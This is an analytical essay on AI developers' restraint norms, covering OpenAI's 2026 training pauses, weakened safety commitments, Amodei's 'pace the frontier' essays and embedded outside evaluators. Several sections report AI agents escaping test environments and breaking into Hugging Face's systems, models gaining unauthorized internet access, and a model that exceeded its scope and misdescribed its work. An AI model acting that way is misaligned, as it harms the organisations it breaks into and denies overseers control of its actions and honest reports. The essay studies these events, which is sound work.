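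Nobody seems to have measured directly whether the attacks changed people's sympathies, but two surveys allow a rough check. The share of Americans who thought AI was moving too fast was almost the same in Pew's February survey, before the attacks, and AP-NORC's September survey, after them. If the attacks had badly discredited the cause of slower AI, the September figure would probably have been lower. However, the OpenAI break-in in July came between the two surveys and could have won back any support the attacks had lost.

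Neither attack visibly changed policy. Voters and officials continued to restrict data centers, and OpenAI continued to train new models. Earlier movements give little reason to expect violence to help. The political scientist Omar Wasow found that nonviolent civil rights protests in the 1960s moved white voters toward the Democrats, while violent protests moved them toward the Republicans. Those were mass protests, which are only loosely comparable to attacks by individuals.

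### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from one of its test environments and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused some frontier training and moved resources to safety. The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by earning rewards, for models OpenAI was preparing to release. OpenAI later said it had also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28.

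The second pause began on September 20, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It covered reinforcement learning and internal use of OpenAI's most capable models and ended on October 1, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI tested its defenses by having teams of agents try to escape, and repaired the weaknesses they found. It then resumed training without internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

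OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The company said the model wasn't as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what kind of work it had done. It released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on November 17, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

Anthropic, whose models had also gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests, took narrower steps. It temporarily suspended some tests that gave its models internet access and delayed a stage of a recent model's pretraining to strengthen security. The length of that delay is unclear.

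All of OpenAI's pauses have therefore ended. The two training pauses lasted less than a month in total, though OpenAI's largest run may have waited longer. Customers who would have received GPT-6.1 Astra sometime in October waited about two and a half to seven weeks for its successor. The pauses delayed both capability and deployment, but the delays were small for a company that had released GPT-6 Astra only in September.

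The rules that outlast the pauses could affect the pace of development more than the pauses themselves. Training without internet access may be slower or produce less capable agents, and OpenAI expects its new safety requirements to delay some releases. If those requirements delayed each new model by a month, the total delay would soon exceed that of the pauses. They could also save time if they prevented another incident that forced OpenAI to stop.

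### Whether incidents or pressure caused them

OpenAI attributed its training pauses to security incidents and said it shelved the release because the model fell short of its standards. It didn't cite public opinion. But a company that had given way to public pressure would probably still prefer to give reasons like these, because admitting that pressure worked would invite more of it.

Employees and the public were applying plenty of pressure at the time, and midterm elections were approaching. OpenAI was also planning to sell shares to the public, but has since postponed the sale until 2027. Another break-in could have frightened investors or led to stricter laws.

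The two explanations predict different things about when a pause starts, what it covers and when it ends. September gives the clearest test.

| | If the incident caused the pause | If outside pressure caused it | What happened in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | At once, even if the public doesn't know | After criticism has built up | On September 20, about five days before OpenAI made it public |
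| Work that stops | Whatever could cause another incident | Whatever critics object to most | Reinforcement learning and internal use of the most capable models |
| Restart | When the company has made repairs | When critics are satisfied or lose interest | After repairs, about five weeks before the elections |

The September evidence mostly points to the incident as the reason OpenAI paused training. OpenAI stopped before outsiders knew there was anything to complain about, and resumed while public interest in AI was still growing. Its managers may have expected the news to come out, though, and acted early so they could say they had already stopped. OpenAI also waited until October 23 to announce that training had resumed. It may have seen no reason to hurry, or been content to let critics think the pause was continuing.

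The August pause is harder to explain. OpenAI announced it about four weeks after disclosing the Hugging Face break-in, so criticism had time to build. But the investigation also took time, and managers may not have known earlier what to fix.

OpenAI may have held back GPT-6.1 Astra for ordinary commercial reasons. Dafoe points out that companies can't sell assistants that misbehave, and a business won't want to give an AI agent access to its files if the agent exceeds its instructions or describes its work misleadingly. OpenAI might therefore have delayed the model even if nobody had feared a catastrophe. Delaying a release because of a danger that customers wouldn't notice would be better evidence of caution.

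The earlier campaigns (the 2023 letter, the hunger strikes and the boycott) put pressure on companies that had not had a serious incident, and none stopped a training run. OpenAI paused training only after its own systems had done something alarming. This suggests that pressure alone, at the levels companies have faced so far, isn't enough to make them pause.

Pressure may still have made OpenAI's response to the incidents stronger. If nobody outside OpenAI had cared about the break-in, the company might have fixed the weakness without stopping its training. An incident does a company more harm when reporters, customers and legislators are already worried, so managers have more reason to stop work until they are sure it won't happen again. On this account, the incidents determined when OpenAI paused, and public concern affected how much work it stopped and for how long.

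OpenAI's records could show whether outside pressure contributed to its longer pauses in August and September. Since July the company has been reviewing its models' past activity, and it has told more than 100 organizations about incidents of unauthorized activity involving its agents. It may have learned of some of these incidents before the public was paying much attention. If managers paused training after serious early incidents that outsiders didn't know about, internal caution would be the better explanation for the later pauses. If they only patched the systems and carried on, outside pressure probably contributed.

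Comparing companies would also help, because they all face roughly the same public but not all have had a serious incident. If a company with no incident of its own stopped training when criticism intensified, that would be good evidence that public pressure can cause a pause without an incident. The pauses disclosed so far come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both had incidents. But both also publish a lot about their safety problems, and a less open rival could have paused without telling anyone.

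## How norms of restraint among AI developers weakened and partly returned

AI developers promised to hold back under certain conditions long before OpenAI paused any training. They later weakened many of those promises, often just as keeping them began to require sacrifices. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic made new promises and started to carry some of them out.

A company that breaks a promise has not necessarily broken a norm. In Bicchieri's sense, a norm existed only if enough developers would keep the promise as long as they believed that others were keeping it and expected them to keep it too. Norm erosion shows when people break the norm more often, go unpunished, or start to defend the breach openly. So when a company changed a promise, it matters who complained and how much the complaint hurt the company.

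### Principles without a penalty

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference on AI at Asilomar, where biologists had met in 1975. The institute kept the 23 principles that at least 90% of participants supported. One was that teams building AI should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards", and another was that systems designed to improve themselves recursively should be subject to "strict safety and control measures". Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, Yann LeCun of Facebook and Elon Musk signed the principles.

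The Asilomar principles didn't define corner-cutting or name anyone to judge it, so it was hard to prove that a signatory had broken them. The institute cited them in 2023 when it asked for a six-month pause, but no leading company paused. The principles are good evidence of what AI researchers thought in 2017, but there is little sign that anyone expected consequences for ignoring them.

OpenAI's charter of April 2018 made a more exact promise. If another careful project came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. OpenAI has never publicly invoked the clause, and it can always say that no rival has come close enough. Few people seem to expect it to invoke the clause, so this promise probably wasn't a norm either.

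### Weapons and military work

After staff protested against Project Maven in 2018, Google ruled out weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". It also ruled out surveillance that violated international norms, but said it would continue other work with the military.

Google removed its entire list of forbidden uses in February 2025. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the decision in a company blog post, writing that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people and that countries were competing to lead in it. They argued that democracies should lead and that companies sharing democratic values should work with governments to protect people and support national security. In the new principles, Google promised human oversight and respect for international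 law and human rights.

The original pledge was a norm at least among Google's staff, who had forced the company to make it. Some still expected Google to keep it. In May 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts. Human rights groups condemned Google for dropping the pledge in 2025, and the Financial Times reported that about 300 DeepMind staff were trying to join a union, partly because of that decision. But there was no wave of resignations like the one in 2018, and Google didn't restore the pledge.

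OpenAI changed its rules more quietly. Until January 2024, its usage policy banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The new version dropped the general ban on military use but still barred customers from developing weapons or harming people. The Intercept noticed and reported the change. OpenAI said it wanted rules that were easy to remember and apply. Anna Makanju, one of its vice presidents, added that the old wording had seemed to forbid work many people would welcome, such as preventing suicide among veterans. OpenAI was already working with the Pentagon's research agency on cybersecurity.

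By the end of 2024 OpenAI was also working with the weapons company Anduril on defenses against drones. The public did little to punish OpenAI until February 2026, when a later contract prompted a boycott. Users may never have known about the old ban, in which case they would not have expected OpenAI to keep it.

### Safety promises that gave way

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team, which would spend four years learning to control superintelligent AI. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to that amount. Its two leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, left that month, and Leike complained publicly that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. Losing Leike was a sanction on OpenAI, since he was one of the field's best-known researchers, but the company still broke up the team and said it would spread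 the work across its research groups.

Several companies had also promised, to the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024, to publish safety reports on their most important models. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one. It said the release was experimental, and published a short report about three weeks later. Sixty British politicians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its promise. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a report and said none was needed because the model wasn't at the frontier.

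When xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report in July 2025, researchers at rival companies objected. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the omission reckless, and Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety irresponsible. An adviser to xAI replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, and xAI published a report about six weeks after the release. The criticism is the best evidence that publishing safety reports had become a norm, since it shows that competitors expected xAI to publish one. The norm was weak, however, because a company could satisfy it late and with very little detail.

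Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on their White House promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The study counted only what companies had disclosed, so a company that had excellent security but didn't describe it would also have scored zero. Without that disclosure, outsiders can't tell whether a company has kept its promise, so they can't enforce it.

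Companies have also written exceptions into their safety policies. Anthropic's policy of September 2023 allowed looser limits only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly building dangerous AI. By October 2024 Anthropic had added that it might lower its safeguards if any other developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection. It argued that it would then add little to the danger, and promised to acknowledge the risk publicly and press the US government to act.

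OpenAI adopted a similar clause in April 2025. To use it, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind wrote that its protections might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

Bicchieri's conditional cooperator, who follows a rule only while others do, might write such a clause. If every company has one, though, a single careless release can loosen standards across the industry. OpenAI's conditions limit how far it could loosen its own standards, but safeguards slightly better than the most careless company's might still be very poor.

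### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 was the first of its kind. It called for stricter safeguards as models became more dangerous, and grouped these safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The company promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safeguards fell behind.

Anthropic weakened a smaller part of its policy first. In 2023 it had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, after tests suggested that the model might help novices build biological weapons. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the company had by then dropped the promise without mentioning it in the main version history. A document linked from the same page discussed the change.

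An Anthropic spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The company later pointed out that its current policy specified which capabilities would require ASL-4. But the original promise had also covered the tests that would warn of those capabilities, and the current policy didn't include those tests.

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped its general pledge to pause. Under the new policy, it would delay development only if it had a significant lead and considered the risk of catastrophe serious. It would also publish a list of safety goals and regular reports on its models' risks. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It also said that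 the science of measuring dangerous capabilities was less clear than it had hoped, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that no company could meet the strictest security standards alone.

Anthropic was now arguing that competition overrides norms, after trying to show the opposite. Safety advocates criticized its decision to drop the promise, but few customers seem to have cared. Within a week, users were switching to Claude because Anthropic had kept another promise by standing up to the Pentagon.

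### Why the promises weakened

Companies could change their promises without losing much, and the reason they give most often for doing so is competition. That fits the clauses about rivals and Anthropic's decision in 2026. It fits the missing safety reports less well, because a company that has already tested its model can write up the results in a few days, although publishing them may help competitors or embarrass the company.

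Government demand better explains the military cases. The Pentagon offered contracts to companies that relaxed their limits. When Anthropic refused to relax limits it had promised to keep, the Trump administration told agencies to stop using its models, which was the heaviest sanction in any of these cases.

New leaders can't be the main reason the norms weakened. Hassabis signed the Asilomar principles and eight years later co-wrote the defense of Google's change. Dario Amodei ran Anthropic both when it pledged to pause and when it dropped that pledge. Investors may have mattered more, because OpenAI and Anthropic needed tens of billions of dollars for computing power. But the companies' need for money rose along with the competition between them, so we can't tell from these cases how much each contributed.

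Companies can escape a promise by redefining its terms, but that doesn't explain why they want to. When Google called a public release experimental and OpenAI said GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model, they claimed that the rule didn't apply. Finnemore and Sikkink would count such excuses as a sign that a norm existed. In February 2026, Anthropic openly defended the change without such an excuse, which is a later stage of the norm's erosion.

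These promises also failed around the time they began to require restraint. The limit on embryo research lost support soon after scientists became able to break it, and Anthropic revised its promise about ASL-4 before it released a model that would have tested it. A company gives up nothing when it makes a promise about distant capabilities, so the promise is weak evidence of what the company will do later.

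California can now fine a developer for breaking its published safety plan. Such enforcement might help, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. Mowshowitz points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a plan for the California law separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as a sign that a company will write one document for the law and another that it means to follow.

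### When proposing a slowdown was close to taboo

In 2022 even people who feared advanced AI mostly avoided proposing that anyone slow down, as Grace complained at the time. In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, warning that advanced AI would kill everyone. When a reporter asked the White House press secretary about the warning that month, people in the room laughed.

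Slowing AI development was never strictly a taboo, because people did consider the idea. A month before the 2023 letter calling for a pause, OpenAI wrote that leading developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increased computing power. But companies rejected doing so immediately. Sam Altman said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Many people outside the industry signed it anyway, so the reluctance to slow down lasted longer inside the industry than outside.

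The norm of restraint among AI developers had weakened considerably by June 2026, when Anthropic said that it wanted the world to be able to pause frontier development. Its cofounder Jack Clark compared the situation to driving a car with only a gas pedal, according to Quartz (2026). Skeptics noted that the proposal came days after the company filed confidentially to go public. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown, partly because Elon Musk would never agree to one.

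Three months later Musk endorsed a slowdown, at least in words. On September 12 Amodei had published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called on developers to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. One reason he gave was that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, which had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The other was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

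Amodei still thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023. The models of that time couldn't deceive people or carry out cyberattacks in any serious way, so studying them would have taught researchers little about those dangers. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and he estimates that an extra year or two, if developers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk. This reasoning answers the objection that people learn about AI by building it, but it also implies that the best time to slow down comes only once the models are already somewhat dangerous.

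His plan had three parts. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with much the same access as employees, which Anthropic committed to at once. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments because some of these agreements could be illegal. Democratic governments would also try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. In the meantime, he wanted to keep advanced chips from China.

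Altman agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Hassabis also expressed support, as Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But Musk added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would slow deployment but not the growth of capabilities, which is close to the opposite of what Amodei had asked for.

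The two governments that mattered most, those of the United States and China, did not welcome the plan. President Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to hold back China's development and preserve American dominance. The charge had some basis, since Amodei wanted a slowdown that kept the United States ahead. The Soviet Union had rejected the Baruch Plan on similar grounds.

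Alberto lists some reasons why the essay got a better reception than earlier proposals. Jacob Coxon's resignation had brought fears about AI to a wide audience, and the break-ins had made them concrete. Two American companies had also pulled well ahead of everyone else. This last reason fits the model by Roussel and colleagues, in which a state with a large lead has the most reason to slow down. But such a lead works against a general norm, because companies that are behind would gain least from following it.

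### Evaluators inside the companies

An agreement to slow down depends on each company believing that the others are keeping to it. Ten days before Amodei's essay, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not temporary decisions by individual companies. Amodei hopes evaluators can provide this verification. In excerpts published in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he says they could check in detail whether a company follows its stated practices. He compares them to bank supervisors, who sometimes work inside the banks they oversee.

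Anthropic first chose the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, although the two already ran a joint business group and Anthropic was to pay for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Nonprofits can avoid that conflict but still need funding. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) who would pay for it all.

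The companies also wanted more control over publication than their leaders had promised. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had spoken of "editorial independence". Unnamed people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said that both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as October 5. The companies worried that evaluators would pass trade secrets to rivals.

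Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports, only to remove confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose any major cuts.

Anthropic announced much better terms ten days later. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describe the company's agreement with the nonprofit METR. OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Its terms differ from Anthropic's in important ways.

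| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people | Six from Apollo for four months; Transluce for about six weeks |
| Internal systems | Laptops, office space and tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, data and records; no access to the staff's messaging system |
| Talking to staff | Employees may share what they would tell a colleague who works on alignment risk | Apollo may talk freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved |
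| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models | Depends on the assessor; Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto; it can remove narrow types of information, and METR can dispute this publicly | Apollo publishes two reports; OpenAI can ask for confidential information to come out, and Apollo can explain how that affects its conclusions |

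Anthropic's terms come close to what Amodei promised, though a model's design may be relevant to how dangerous it is. METR is so far the only evaluator with this much access. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, for instance, needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes.

OpenAI's terms give its assessors much less access than Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have real permission to speak with staff. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. METR's main assessment covers only OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which OpenAI admits is narrower than METR proposed.

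Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes this case most harshly, though the magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI. It objects that a company that approves whom the assessors speak to can keep them away from anyone who might embarrass it. The three safety researchers OpenAI had fired in October raised a similar concern.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI responded that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the assessments over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was sharing some of its most sensitive tools and models. Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. Apollo can also report when OpenAI refuses to confirm something, so readers can at least learn that information is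 missing.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the program but points out the more basic problem that none of the four assessors is responsible for checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which was the assessors' main purpose in Amodei's plan. He also notes that OpenAI justified the program by the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. The accord sets a lower standard, so judging the program against it makes OpenAI appear to have kept its promise. This redefinition came about two months after the pledge and is the same kind as the one in 2025.

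The criticism is a sign that a norm is forming, because researchers and reporters now expect embedded evaluators to have access similar to that of employees. They objected within a day when OpenAI offered less, whereas nobody reacted that way to breaches of the Asilomar principles.

### What Anthropic delayed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on November 30, Amodei revealed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reported that the start moved from November to January 2027. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. It still did small-scale research on new models.

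Amodei said no security incident had caused the delay, and he called six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic never publicly invoked its written pledge to pause, yet it slowed down nine months after dropping it. This suggests that the wording of a company's policy is a poor guide to what it will do.

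The delay may hold back capabilities by less than six weeks, because researchers can improve their methods while they wait and Anthropic can use the chips for other work. Anthropic also released two new frontier models in November, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno. So far, the company has delayed the start of its next model but has not slowed sales of its current ones.

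Anthropic will also try out a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research meant to make later models more capable. It can still use the model for safety and security research if it judges that to be safe. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of around 60 to 90 days, which regulators could extend. The aim is to give people time to study each model before it helps build the next.

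A simple calculation gives an idea of how much this would slow research. Suppose that researchers work *s* times as fast with the new model as with the old one, and have to wait *w* days before using it. They continue at the old speed in the meantime, so the delay is

$$\text{delay} = w\left(1-\frac{1}{s}\right)$$

If the new model makes research 30% faster, a 14-day wait delays research by about three days and a 90-day wait by about three weeks. If it doubles the speed, the delays are 7 and 45 days. The rule would therefore slow research more as AI became better at AI research, which is the situation that worries Amodei. Anthropic's version barely slows research now, but it creates the procedure that a longer wait would need.

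Amodei also proposed that the law require risk assessments before companies train a new frontier model or use it internally, and that it let regulators block training as well as release. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas. He says nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

### Self-interest and cheap talk

The most cynical reading is that all this was marketing. Anthropic called for an option to pause just after filing for its share sale, and Amodei's second essay came 11 days after the shares began trading. The shares rose 5% that day. Their price had been volatile, so the rise doesn't prove that investors liked the delay, but they evidently didn't punish the company for it. A reputation for caution may well attract customers and investors, which would give a company a selfish reason to be cautious for as long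 as the reputation depends on real caution.

Amodei hopes that competition for recruits will spread safety practices among AI companies, as part of what he calls a race to the top. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies that lost out. He says those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice after a few candidates have told them. This would be a sanction in Bicchieri's sense, since a company that ignores the norm loses staff. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates name whichever practice they think will please Anthropic, so rivals may get a false idea of what recruits want. OpenAI's evaluator program also suggests that a rival can copy a practice's name and leave out the expensive parts.

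A general slowdown would also help the two leading companies keep their lead. That gives smaller competitors and China a good reason to distrust the proposal, but it could still be sincere and useful. A norm that serves the interests of those who must follow it is more likely to last, as the halt in nuclear testing has.

Cheap talk is a statement that a speaker can make without giving anything up, and would make whatever their intentions. Altman's agreement in September and Musk's endorsement both fit that description. Moving more than 100 engineers to other work and letting METR publish findings that Anthropic can't veto do not. The training delay is harder to classify. It would be a large sacrifice if Anthropic was ready to start in November, but only the company knows whether it was. METR's staff might be able to find out, which would be a good early test of how useful embedded evaluators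 are.

Other critics accept that Amodei is sincere but think he asks for too little. Representative Greg Casar responded, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better", and repeated his call for a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every country took part. If he would, his objection is about trust, and better verification could remove it. If he wouldn't, Anthropic wouldn't agree to a full halt even if its rivals promised to stop too.

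Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is vaguer than the pledge the company dropped in February, which tied a pause to particular safeguards for particular capabilities. Outsiders could in principle have checked whether Anthropic kept that pledge, but they can't check what its leaders believe.

Anthropic has said it will postpone pretraining again if its safety and security work isn't good enough in January. A second delay would hurt the company's competitive position more than the first, because its rivals would have had longer to catch up or pull ahead.
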